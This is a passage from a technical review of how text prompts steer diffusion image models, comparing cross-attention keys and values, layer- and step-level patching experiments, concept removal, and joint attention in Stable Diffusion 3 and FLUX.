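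They also argue that inaccurate maps do little harm. In an image with a yellow kitchen and black and white tiles, the map for "yellow" faintly covered the tiles, yet the tiles showed no yellow once the values had changed. But another of their examples suggests that inaccurate maps can do harm. In a picture of a bird and a bear, the map for "bird" also covered the bear's mouth, and the bear ended up with something like a beak.

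### Teaching a model a new object

Personalisation methods teach a model to draw a specific object, such as someone's teddy bear, from a few photographs. Some of these methods can train keys and values separately, which gives another way to compare them.

Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, treat keys as a "where" pathway and values as a "what" pathway. They found that earlier personalization methods often overfit in the "where" pathway. The new word being taught to the model drew attention across the whole image, and the model ignored the rest of the prompt. Their method, Perfusion, therefore gives the new word the keys of a broader category and trains its values.

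It does this by changing how each key or value layer handles a text vector e:

h = W·e⊥ + g · o*

The layer's ordinary matrix W processes e⊥, the part of the vector unrelated to the new word. The rest of the vector produces a fixed output o*, and g, a number between 0 and 1, controls how strongly that output applies. For keys, o* is the key of the category word, taken from "A photo of a teddy", while for values, o* is learned during training. The method also trains the new word's input to the text encoder, so training changes more than the values.

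Tewel and colleagues compared locked keys with trained keys in Stable Diffusion 1.5, measuring how closely the images resembled the photographs and how well they matched the prompt. Images made with trained keys resembled the photographs more closely, including in pose, but matched new prompts less well. Locked keys gave a better trade-off between the two and allowed larger changes, such as a cat reading a book in a human-like posture. With longer training, however, images made with locked keys drifted towards the general category, and one toy cat came to look like a generic toy.

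People also ranked images from Perfusion and two other methods, for 11 objects with 24 prompts each. On a scale where 3 is best, Perfusion averaged 2.18, Custom Diffusion 2.06 and DreamBooth 1.75. Custom Diffusion trains both keys and values, but it also differs from Perfusion in several other ways, so this result is weaker evidence about keys than the comparison within Perfusion.

In *ConceptSplit*, Lim, Won and colleagues (2025) compared keys and values more completely, using Stable Diffusion 2.1. They trained small add-on matrices for the keys, the values or both, and applied them only to the word for the new object. The table leaves out a further step in their method that separates the attention maps of different objects. "Similarity" compares the object with its photographs using DINO, an image-recognition network, for prompts that don't specify a background. The last two columns give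 the share of images in which a detector found all the requested objects.

| Objects | Trained part | Similarity | All objects found, no background | All objects found, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keys | 0.175 | 0.910 | 0.980 |
| 1 | values | 0.809 | 0.942 | 0.972 |
| 1 | both | 0.446 | 0.940 | 0.970 |
| 2 | keys | 0.300 | 0.560 | 0.390 |
| 2 | values | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.052 |
| 2 | both | 0.474 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
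| 3 | keys | 0.343 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| 3 | values | 0.455 | 0.012 | 0.074 |
| 3 | both | 0.433 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Training the values alone gave the best similarity for any number of objects. Training the keys alone could hardly teach the model what a single object looked like, which makes sense because the original values still encoded an ordinary dog or cat. An ordinary dog still passes the detector, so the same images could score well in the other columns. With two objects and a background, however, the detector found both objects in about half of the images when both keys and values were trained, but in only 5 per cent when the values were trained alone.

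Lim and colleagues argue that changing the keys disrupts the attention maps. In an ordinary run, a word's map starts diffuse and gradually concentrates on one region. They measured this with entropy, which is lower when attention is more concentrated. For "dog", entropy fell by an average of 0.0036 per step in the original model and 0.0030 with trained values, but only 0.0003 with trained keys and 0.0004 with both trained. The results for "cat" were similar. The maps shown for the versions with trained keys also look noisy.

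### Why trained keys are weaker evidence than patched keys

Yi and colleagues found that new keys changed the image little, while Lim and colleagues found that new keys could spoil it, but the two groups tested different kinds of keys. Yi and colleagues took keys from another prompt, so the unmodified model could have produced them. Lim and colleagues tested keys from a model trained to reproduce a few photographs, and such training can create keys that no ordinary prompt would produce. Damage from those keys shows that the attention maps are sensitive to keys, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary prompt's effect passes through the keys.

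Freezing part of a model also limits how much it can memorise. Tewel and colleagues used an average of only 6.5 photographs per object, so some of the benefit of locked keys may come from training fewer parameters. A fairer test would train the same small number of parameters in each condition and tune the settings separately for each.

The trained values can also adapt to the fixed keys. Tewel and colleagues suggest this is why their toy cat became more generic. The values may have learned features of the category because those features made the image's queries match the locked keys better. If so, training the values changed the maps indirectly, and we can't tell from the final image how much of the effect came from content and how much from routing. In a patch, the experimenter can at least store the old maps and write them back.

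These studies show that new values can make a model draw a particular object even when the keys for the object's word stay the same or nearly the same. This supports the idea that values carry much of an object's appearance, but it doesn't show that values are enough to determine where the object goes.

### Removing a concept from the value pathway

Another approach is to change W_V·W_O, the matrix product that turns text into image features. Bae and colleagues split it by singular value decomposition for each attention head:

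W_V·W_O = Σᵢ σᵢ · uᵢ · yᵢᵀ

Each component reads one direction uᵢ in the text vectors and writes one direction yᵢ into the image features, with strength σᵢ. To find the components that respond to a concept, they compared two prompts, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They averaged the text vectors of each prompt into one vector, c̄, and computed for every component

Δᵢ = σᵢ · (c̄_concept·uᵢ − c̄_base·uᵢ)

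They ranked the components of all heads by the size of Δᵢ and selected the top ones. Removing them from the matrices, or strengthening them, requires no training.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, removing the top 15 to 20 per cent of components eliminated the concept from the images and left most other things in place. Removing more than 30 per cent could damage the whole image. When Bae and colleagues instead kept only the selected components, the images for Van Gogh and Picasso showed patterns typical of the style without the scene, and those for neon light showed glowing outlines. The images for nudity still showed complete human figures, so such content seems harder to separate from the rest of the picture.

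They tested removing nudity more systematically in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts designed to produce nude images. Removing 20 per cent of the components lowered the share of images that a detector flagged from 50.7 to 8.5 per cent on one set of prompts, and from 97.9 to 41.1 per cent on the hardest set. Some existing methods did better, including one that reached 10.5 per cent on the hardest set.

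[SOS] is the same in both prompts, so it cancels out of the difference. If the average covers all 77 positions, most of what remains comes from the padding after the prompt. *Padding Tone* reports that Stable Diffusion 2 hardly uses this padding. The selection worked anyway, perhaps because the word and padding vectors change in similar directions.

These experiments show that style and other concepts depend on the value pathway, and partly on a limited set of its components. Fifteen to 20 per cent is still a large part of the pathway, and it would help to know the effect of removing the same number of components at random. The experiments also don't compare values with keys, because Bae and colleagues did not remove matching components from W_Q·W_Kᵀ. Removing those might also weaken a style, for instance by reducing attention to "Van Gogh".

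### What this leaves open about keys

The different kinds of evidence about values agree reasonably well. New values can change an object, its colour and its style, and removing parts of the value pathway can remove a style. But each result was tested only narrowly. The scores for a value patch come from end tokens in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the human comparisons come from a diluted change to the words in version 1.4, and the similarity scores come from objects that a model learned from a few photographs.

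There is less evidence on keys, and most of it is indirect. In the end-token test, keys had little effect on which objects appeared, but the scores could not detect changes in position. The missing sheep and the noisy maps of trained keys suggest that the keys of object words can have a large effect. Liu and colleagues also found that classifiers can identify a word from its attention map, so keys may differ in more than the place they select.

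A natural next test would be to replace only an ordinary noun's key in an unmodified model, then only its value, and measure both what the model draws and where. None of these studies did this. "Values carry more of the prompt's effect" is a fair summary for content, but it remains untested for layout.

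## In which layers and at which steps does a patch matter?

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, so with 50 denoising steps there are 800 combinations of layer and step at which to patch keys, values or attention maps. Researchers have found that a few neighbouring layers could control an artist's style, a person's identity or the letters on a sign. They also found that most of the prompt's effect comes early in denoising, though how early depends on the model and on what the prompt asks for.

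### Restoring one layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. Causal tracing comes from research on language models and compares three runs:

1. The clean run generates an image from a caption such as "a bicycle in the style of Van Gogh".
2. The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise to the embedding of the words under study, here "Van Gogh", so the image loses the style.
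3. The restored run repeats the corrupted run, but overwrites one layer's activations with those from the clean run at every step.

A layer counts as causal if the restored image matches the caption again, as measured by CLIP score. To set the threshold, people judged restored images for ten prompts per attribute, and Basu and colleagues used the lowest average score among the layers those people accepted. They then applied this threshold to a larger set, with 168 captions for objects, 560 each for style and colour, and others for actions.

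Among 70 tested U-Net layers of all kinds, causal ones appeared throughout the network, most densely in the upsampling half. The causal layers differed between attributes. For example, the first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers were not causal, although one in the middle block was causal for actions. Much of the information seemed to be in convolutional and self-attention layers.

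Restoring a layer can bring back the image even if the prompt doesn't enter through that layer, because the restored activations may already contain a partly finished picture. Restoring a cross-attention layer replaces its whole output with the output from the clean run, which depends on that run's queries as well as its text. A convolutional layer has no direct access to the prompt, but its clean activations contain prompt information that earlier layers and steps have already processed. In a further test, Basu and colleagues added noise to the entire text embedding, and restoring certain layers still brought back an image close to the original.

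### Giving a few layers another prompt

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer models. In SDXL only about 5 per cent of the layers were causal, and in DeepFloyd IF they found no strong causal layer. They therefore developed LocoGen, which intervenes only on the text input to cross-attention layers.

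LocoGen feeds the embedding of a target prompt to m adjacent cross-attention layers at every step, while all other layers keep the original prompt's embedding. In a standard U-Net, this patches the keys and values of those m layers. The target prompt lacks the attribute under study or contains a different version of it. The target is "dog" for Snoopy and "Prince Charles" for "the British monarch". The change applies only to the conditional pass of classifier-free guidance.

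With M layers, there are M − m + 1 windows of m adjacent layers to test. Choosing three of SDXL's 70 layers therefore takes 68 tests, compared with 54,740 if the layers didn't have to be adjacent. For each window, LocoGen generates images from a set of prompts and averages their CLIP scores. It selects the window that most lowers the match with the original prompt for style and objects, or most raises the match with the target prompt for facts.

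The starting layers are consistent throughout the paper, but the values of m are not:

| Model | Attribute | First layer | m in the main text | m in the figure caption | m in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | style | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | objects, facts | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | style | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | objects | 8 | not given | 3 | 3 |
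| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | facts | 7 | not given | 3 | 3 |
| SDXL | style | 45 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| SDXL | facts | 45 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| SDXL | objects | 15 | 5 | not given | 5 |

The disagreement affects the width of the window but not the main finding. In SDXL, three layers are 4 per cent of the total and five are 7 per cent.

Reusing the layer numbers also requires checking how they were counted, because the paper counts in two ways. An appendix numbers the key and value matrices separately, from 0 to 31 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so "6 and 7" would be the keys and values of a single layer. Elsewhere the paper counts 16 layers. If the layer numbers follow that second count, the window for objects and facts includes the U-Net's middle layer, where the resolution is coarsest, and the window for style starts one or two layers after it.

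OpenJourney, a model fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, had the same control layers as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the architecture matters more than the training data, but fine-tuning may have left the layers' roles unchanged.

In DeepFloyd IF, by contrast, the layers that mattered depended on the prompt as well as the type of attribute. With m = 3, "the British monarch" responded to patches starting at layer 6 and "the President of the United States" to patches starting at layer 12. For styles, the starting layer was 12 for Van Gogh and 16 for Monet. Averaging over many prompts could hide these differences or make control look more spread out across layers than it is for any one prompt.

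### How complete was the control?

Five people compared 132 pairs of images, each with one normal image and one from a run in which the chosen layers received the target prompt. They rated the change in the attribute from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The headline result is that 92.58 per cent of ratings were above 1, but that includes many partial changes:

| Attribute | Rated 2 or higher (per cent) | Rated 3 or higher | Rated 4 or higher | Rated 5 |
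|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.3 | 63.6 | 37.5 | 13.9 |
| Objects | 92.2 | 81.1 | 62.2 | 39.4 |
| Facts | 100.0 | 95.8 | 86.7 | 59.2 |

Patching a few layers was usually enough to replace one public figure with another, but seldom removed a painter's style completely. The result for facts comes from only two prompts.

Neither the ratings nor the CLIP scores show whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. The raters judged only the attribute, and a low CLIP score against "a house in the style of Van Gogh" could mean that the style, the house, or both had disappeared.

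Basu and colleagues got further evidence by editing the model's weights. Let X_orig hold text vectors from prompts with the attribute, one per row, and X_target the matching vectors from prompts without it. For a key or value matrix Ŵ in the chosen layers, they computed the new matrix W that minimises

‖X_orig·W − X_target·Ŵ‖² + λ‖W − Ŵ‖²

The first term makes the old words produce the keys or values of the new ones, and the second keeps W close to the original matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly, so no training is necessary:

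W = (X_origᵀ·X_orig + λI)⁻¹ (X_origᵀ·X_target·Ŵ + λŴ)

In Stable Diffusion and SDXL, editing the chosen layers removed styles, altered trademarked characters and updated facts. In some examples with objects and facts, it worked better than editing all layers. The edits failed in DeepFloyd IF, even in layers where swapping the embedding had worked. Basu and colleagues suspect this is because its T5 text encoder has no causal mask, so information about "Van Gogh" is spread over several tokens and the edit changes only one of them.

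### Why the two methods can disagree

Causal tracing found information in much of the U-Net but little in cross-attention layers, while LocoGen found a few cross-attention layers that control an attribute. Both results can be correct, because restoring a layer and replacing it answer different questions. Suppose that only two layers, A and B, can produce a style:

| How the style depends on A and B | Corrupt both, restore A | Leave both intact, replace A |
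|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | the style returns | the style remains |
| Both layers are necessary | the style stays missing | the style disappears |

Restoration finds every layer that is sufficient to recover the attribute, so the information looks widespread if several layers are. Replacement finds layers that are necessary for the attribute, so it misses a layer if another can compensate for it.

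The results for cross-attention in Stable Diffusion look more like the second row. Restoring one cross-attention layer seldom brought back an attribute, but replacing the text in two neighbouring layers often weakened or removed one. This is only a partial explanation because the methods also differ in other ways. Causal tracing restores one layer, while LocoGen replaces several. Causal tracing also corrupts words with random noise, which no real prompt would produce, and copies activations that contain information about the image, whereas LocoGen changes only the text.

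Information from the prompt could enter through a few cross-attention layers and then spread through the rest of the network. If so, LocoGen would locate the layers where it enters, and causal tracing would locate the many places it affects.

### The layers that control lettering

Lettering is easier to test than style, because software can read a word from an image and compare it with the word in the prompt. Staniszewski and colleagues used simple prompts of the form "A sign that says '…'" and more varied ones, such as one describing flowers in a garden with a word written among them. The source and target prompts in each pair differed only in the word to be written.

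They patched each cross-attention layer separately, using the target prompt's embedding or its cached text keys and values. They then evaluated the patched images with an OCR score and SSIM. The OCR score, from 0 to 1, compares the recognized characters with those of the intended word. SSIM measures how similar the patched image is to the original, with 1 for identical images. They used ordinary text-recognition software for the OCR score because models that also interpret the scene tended to output words that weren't in the image.

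Patching had the strongest effect at layers 55 to 57 of SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers, layer 17 of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and layer 10 of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. These layers contain 0.61, 0.21 and 0.23 per cent of the models' parameters, respectively. The choice of word depends on text entering at these layers, but the rest of the model may still matter for drawing the letters.

In SDXL, they also varied the number of patched layers:

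| Patched layers | OCR score, source word | OCR score, target word | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 55–56 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 55–57 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 54–63 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 34–63 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| all 70 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The target word scores 0.19 even without a patch because different words share letters. The highest score is 0.34 because SDXL often misspells words. Patching layers 55 to 57 raised the score by 0.13, which is 87 per cent of the possible increase of 0.15. Patching layer 55 alone disrupted the old word without introducing the new one.

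The background barely changed until the patch included layers 34 to 53. Including them added almost nothing to the lettering but lowered SSIM from 0.89 to 0.78. If the two papers number layers the same way, this range includes the layers LocoGen identified for style and facts.

A word on a sign can affect the lettering through some layers and the rest of the picture through others. In another test, Staniszewski and colleagues generated a young man with a strong emotion on his face, holding a sign with an insult. When they gave Stable Diffusion 3 a milder text in every layer, his expression became less angry and more neutral. When they patched only layer 10, the text on the sign changed, but his expression did not become more neutral.

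### Do those layers respond to anything else?

To test how specialised the layers are, Staniszewski and colleagues divided each prompt into a template, such as "A book cover with text", and the word to be written. They gave the selected layers one of three prompts and kept the source prompt in all the others. They then used CLIP scores to measure how well the image matched each template.

| Model | Prompt in the selected layers | CLIP, source template | CLIP, target template | OCR, source word | OCR, target word |
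|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | source template, source word | 0.727 | 0.436 | 0.354 | 0.206 |
| SDXL | source template, target word | 0.732 | 0.436 | 0.194 | 0.324 |
| SDXL | target template, target word | 0.724 | 0.440 | 0.203 | 0.331 |
| DeepFloyd IF | source template, source word | 0.721 | 0.453 | 0.554 | 0.244 |
| DeepFloyd IF | source template, target word | 0.729 | 0.453 | 0.260 | 0.475 |
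| DeepFloyd IF | target template, target word | 0.721 | 0.465 | 0.275 | 0.452 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | source template, source word | 0.675 | 0.443 | 0.544 | 0.231 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | source template, target word | 0.599 | 0.443 | 0.266 | 0.333 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | target template, target word | 0.684 | 0.446 | 0.276 | 0.304 |

The patch changed the word in the image, but the scene still matched the source prompt. Three layers would be unlikely to override the scene that the other 67 layers of SDXL receive. The new template's small effect is more informative. Its score rose by at most 0.012 in any model. Images generated entirely from the target prompt would show how far that score could have risen.

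Stable Diffusion 3 gave the weakest result. Its patch removed the source word more reliably than it produced the target word. The target word scored 0.333 at best, compared with 0.544 for the source word in an unpatched image. The match with the source template also fell when only the word changed, but not when both the word and the template changed, which is hard to explain.

Fine-tuning gave some independent support. In SDXL, training small add-on matrices in layers 55 to 57 improved the lettering much more than training them in other sets of three neighbouring layers. Training some of those other sets made the lettering worse than the original model's.

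All these experiments patch keys and values together, so they can't separate the effects of routing from those of content. They also don't show whether routing, content or both matter in the layers that LocoGen found. One could test this by patching only the keys or only the values in those layers.

### Text acts mostly in the early steps

Yi and colleagues studied when the prompt acts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They converted cross-attention maps and finished images into edge drawings and compared the outlines. The maps approached the final outlines early in the run, and in their example the maps had recognisable shapes after ten of fifty steps. They note that Zhang and colleagues also found that the maps converge during denoising, in *Cross-Attention Makes Inference Cumbersome in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024).

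The reason for this order lies in how noise affects an image. Any image is a sum of slow variations across the picture, which make up its broad shapes, and rapid ones, which make up its fine detail. In natural images, the slow variations are much stronger. Gaussian noise has the same average strength at every frequency. If P is the strength of the image at some frequency and N that of the noise, their ratio at step t is

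ᾱₜ·P / ((1 − ᾱₜ)·N)

Suppose P/N is 99 for a broad shape and 1 for a fine texture. The shape becomes as strong as the noise when ᾱₜ reaches 0.01, near the start of generation, but the texture does so only when ᾱₜ reaches 0.5. The model can therefore determine broad shapes much earlier than fine textures.

To test whether the prompt follows the same schedule, Yi and colleagues repeated their end-token swap, using the donor's end tokens in the early steps and the recipient's own after that. With only a few early steps of donor tokens, the image reflected the donor prompt nearly as much as it did with donor tokens throughout.

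They also removed the text completely in the later steps and kept only the unconditional prediction. In a model where text enters only through cross-attention, this has the same effect as patching every layer with the keys and values of an empty prompt. The table gives CLIP scores, which measure how well the images match the prompt, averaged over 30,000 images.

| First steps with text, of 50 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PixArt-alpha |
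|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (normal) | 31.04 | 31.41 | 28.16 |
| 40 | 31.00 | 31.41 | 27.98 |
| 30 | 30.89 | 31.36 | 25.72 |
| 20 | 30.49 | 31.11 | 19.64 |
| 10 | 28.17 | 29.72 | 14.99 |
| 0 | 16.68 | 16.71 | 14.59 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, text in the first ten steps produced 80 per cent of the total gain in the score, and text in the first twenty produced 96 per cent. Likewise, in the reverse experiment, withholding the text early in the run made the images differ most from normal ones.

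PixArt-alpha, a transformer model, needed the text for longer. Text in the first ten steps gave only 3 per cent of the gain, and text in the first twenty gave 37 per cent. With a different sampler, DPM-Solver, and 25 steps in total, text in the first ten steps gave 92 per cent of the gain. The 37 and 92 per cent results both came from using text for the first 40 per cent of the run. A step number or percentage from one set-up therefore may not apply to another, since samplers can remove different amounts of noise by the same point.

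Yi and colleagues explain the decline through classifier-free guidance. Once the latent fits the prompt, guidance has little left to correct, and they found that the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions shrank during the run. If they are right, late text has little effect because it agrees with the picture, and a new prompt that contradicts the picture might still have an effect at the same step.

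Converging maps are weaker evidence than the results of removing the text, because a layer's output can stop changing and still be necessary at every step. The caching method mentioned earlier stores such an output and reuses it. Removing the text tests whether the output is necessary, at least for what a CLIP score can detect, which may not include small details.

### When can a new word still change the image?

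In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) added a concept to the prompt partway through generation. For example, they started with "a realistic photo of a person" and switched at a chosen step to "a realistic photo of an old person" for the rest of the run. A vision-language model then judged whether the person in the finished image was old.

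Concept insertion success at that step is the share of successful runs, averaged over several seeds. The base prompt doesn't specify the person's age, so the model determines it during generation, and the test measures how late the prompt can still change it. Before the test, Sammani and colleagues replaced any seed whose base image already showed the concept.

The study tested about 800 combinations of concepts and contexts in five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. To compare concepts, it recorded the switch points at which insertion success fell below 50 and 70 per cent. Success never rose when the switch came later, so these points show roughly how late a concept can still be inserted.

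Style, colour, season, weather and time of day had to enter early, and their chances of success dropped over a narrow range of steps. Age and gender became fixed around the middle of the run. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, needed an especially early switch. The setting also mattered, and a concept that could be added late in an outdoor scene could require an early switch indoors. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which use a newer training method called rectified flow, generally needed earlier switches than the older diffusion models.

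A patch that changes style has to act early, even though detail forms after shape, because a sketch or a painting differs from a photograph in its broad areas of light and colour as well as its texture, and those areas form early. Adding a horse to a living room requires both a large new shape and a scene with space for it. A patch can probably change age later because wrinkles and grey hair fit on an existing face.

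Sammani and colleagues also tried the reverse, starting with the concept and then removing the word. The results were less stable and harder to interpret, so they didn't use them as a main measure. The time when a concept can no longer be added is not necessarily the time when it can no longer be removed.

Their switches change the text in all layers. Staniszewski and colleagues varied the starting step while patching only the layers that control lettering:

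| Model | First steps left unpatched | OCR score, simple signs | SSIM, simple signs | OCR score, varied prompts | SSIM, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| SDXL | 4 of 50 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 0 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
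| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2 of 28 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

Starting the patch slightly later usually made the image a little more similar to the original. The lettering mostly stayed the same, although the paper concludes that it improves too, and on simple signs in Stable Diffusion 3 it became clearly worse. Shifting the start by two of the 28 steps can therefore affect which word appears.

### How a patch at one step affects all later steps

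A patch affects later steps through the latent. The two DDIM operations from the first section combine into

zₜ₋₁ = aₜ·zₜ + bₜ·ε̃ₜ

with aₜ = √(ᾱₜ₋₁ / ᾱₜ) and bₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) − aₜ·√(1 − ᾱₜ). If a patch changes the conditional prediction by D, the next latent changes by bₜ·s·D, where s is the guidance scale. Even if the experimenter stops patching, the queries and maps at the next step therefore differ in every cross-attention layer, including the first.

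A small change δ in the latent at a later step u becomes approximately

(aᵤ + bᵤ·Jᵤ)·δ

at the step after it, where the matrix Jᵤ describes how the guided prediction responds to a change in the latent. An early patch passes through many such multiplications. Whether they amplify its effect or erase it depends on the model and on the kind of change.

An invented example shows both possibilities. The latent is a single number x that starts at 0. The final image is a bird if x ends up negative and a chair if it ends up positive. At each of four steps, the sampler multiplies x by a constant and then adds the text's contribution, which is −1 for the recipient prompt and +1 for the donor prompt.

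| Steps with the donor's text | Final x if each step doubles x | Final x if each step halves x |
|---|---|---|
| none | −15 | −1.875 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.625 |
| 4 | −13 | 0.125 |
| 1–2 | 9 | −1.125 |
| 2–4 | −1 | 1.625 |
| 1–4 | 15 | 1.875 |

If each step doubles x, patching only the first step produces a chair, and patching all the later steps doesn't. If each step halves x, the first patch's effect fades and the last patch determines the result. Yi and colleagues' results suggest that broad shapes in Stable Diffusion behave more like the first case. Fine texture may behave differently.

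In the example, the effects of separate patches on x add up exactly because every operation is linear. If each step doubles x, the donor's text adds 16 at the first step, 8 at the second, 4 at the third and 2 at the fourth, for a total of 30. A diffusion model is not linear, and after a large early change, a later patch may act on a different picture. Subtracting the result of a five-step patch from that of a ten-step patch therefore doesn't give the effect of patching only the last five of those steps.

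A single-step patch gives the clearest evidence about timing because the donor's text is present at only one step. But the recipient's text acts at every other step and may undo the patch's effect. If the image doesn't change, the layer might be irrelevant, or one step might be too short. A single-step map patch can also fail because, by the middle of the run, the donor's map may not fit the layout of the recipient's image. A key-value patch avoids this problem.

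Patching a window of steps gives the donor's text more time to affect the image, and the position of the window determines what the result means. An early window, as in Prompt-to-Prompt's word swap or Yi and colleagues' swap of end tokens, tests whether the donor's influence survives the recipient's later text. A window that runs to the end, as in Sammani and colleagues' prompt switches, tests whether the picture can still change when the patch begins. To test the middle steps alone, an experimenter has to start the patch late and stop it before the end.

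Patching at every step measures the total effect and is the best way to find layers that might matter. Causal tracing and LocoGen both work this way, so a layer they identify might act throughout the run or only in its first few steps. The order of layers in the U-Net doesn't show which steps matter, because every layer runs at every step. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the layers for style come after those for objects, yet Sammani and colleagues found that style is among the first things to become fixed during the run.

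## What changes when text and image tokens share one attention operation?

In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, text and image tokens attend to one another in joint attention, so there is no separate cross-attention layer to patch. Each layer updates both kinds of token, so text keys and values no longer stay constant during a run. The patches described so far still have counterparts, but a patch to the text can also change how strongly image positions attend to one another.

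### One softmax for both

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced joint attention for Stable Diffusion 3. In its tests, the new design did better than a similar transformer with cross-attention on validation loss, CLIP score and FID. The model divides the latent into patches of 2 × 2 positions and treats each as a token. For a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, 77 from CLIP and 256 from T5.

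The network is a stack of transformer blocks. Each one does the following:

1. It normalises the text and image features, then scales and shifts them by amounts that depend on the step number and on a single vector that summarises the prompt.
2. It computes queries, keys and values for both, using separate matrices for text and image.
3. It joins the two sets and runs one attention operation over all tokens.
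4. It splits the output into a text part and an image part, adds each to its own features, and passes each through its own small network.

*Generative Models* describes the third step as combining cross-attention with self-attention inside each modality. In symbols, the image and text outputs of one head are

O_img = M_ii·V_img + M_it·V_txt

O_txt = M_ti·V_img + M_tt·V_txt

where the four M's are blocks of one large attention map:

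| Part of the map | Queries from | Keys from | Size per head in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Counterpart in a U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text, M_it | image | text | 4,096 × 333 | cross-attention map |
| Image-to-image, M_ii | image | image | 4,096 × 4,096 | self-attention map |
| Text-to-image, M_ti | text | image | 333 × 4,096 | none |
| Text-to-text, M_tt | text | text | 333 × 333 | none |

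The earlier models' cross-attention map corresponds to the image-to-text part, which makes up 7 per cent of the entries. This report names each part with the queries first, as *Seg4Diff* (2025) does. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, by Shin, Hwang and colleagues, puts the keys first, so its "T2I" is the image-to-text part.

Shin and colleagues found that the image-to-text and text-to-image parts both link words to regions of the image, but the image-to-text part gives clearer outlines. In that part, a word can have a high weight at many image positions at once, whereas in the text-to-image part each word divides its weight among all 4,096 image tokens. The text-to-text part is mostly diagonal, so each text token attends mainly to itself.

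Some models differ from this design. FLUX.1 has 19 blocks of this kind, followed by 38 that use the same weights for text and image tokens. *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls the first kind dual-stream and the second single-stream. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium adds a separate self-attention operation for image tokens in its first 13 blocks.

The prompt also enters the network through the summary vector in the first step. FLUX.1 uses CLIP only for this vector and takes all its text tokens from T5. Copying every text key and value from a donor run may therefore not reproduce the donor image, even with the same seed, unless the experimenter also copies the summary vector.

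### Text features that change with the image

Every cross-attention layer in a U-Net receives the same text embedding, whereas the text features in a joint-attention model change from block to block, as *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) points out. Text tokens also attend to image tokens, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers from this that the text features contain information about the current image that later layers can use.

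An experimenter therefore can't just give a later block the donor prompt's original embedding, so Staniszewski and colleagues cached text keys and values in Stable Diffusion 3. The cache has to cover every step as well as every layer, because the latent and the step number both affect the text features.

In the first block, the cached text keys and values depend only on the prompt and the step, but from the second block onwards they can also depend on the image. Two runs with the same prompt and different seeds can therefore have different text keys in these later blocks, so patching keys and values between them may change the image. If the prompts differ, the patch can bring in information about the donor's image as well as its prompt. To avoid this, an experimenter can run the donor prompt on the recipient's current latent at every step and take the keys and values from that pass.

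The experimenter must also choose which queries use the patched keys and values. If text queries use them too, the patch changes the text features passed to later blocks, so a value patch in one block can alter the text keys and values in later ones. In a U-Net, a value patch can affect later cross-attention only through the queries. To test the patch's direct effect on the image, the experimenter can apply it to the image queries only.

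### Replacing part of a row

As in DeepFloyd IF, if you copy only the image-to-text part of the attention map from another run, an image token's row of weights usually no longer sums to 1.

Suppose that, at one image position, the recipient's attention weights are 0.05 and 0.15 on two words and 0.80 on all image tokens together. The donor's weights are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. For the last row of the table, I assume exponentiated scores of 0.5, 1.5 and 8 in the recipient, and 4.5, 1.5 and 9 in the donor.

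| Method | First word | Second word | Image tokens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the text weights and change nothing else | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Copy them and shrink the image weights to fit | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Copy them and rescale them to the recipient's total for text | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Copy the text scores before the softmax | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

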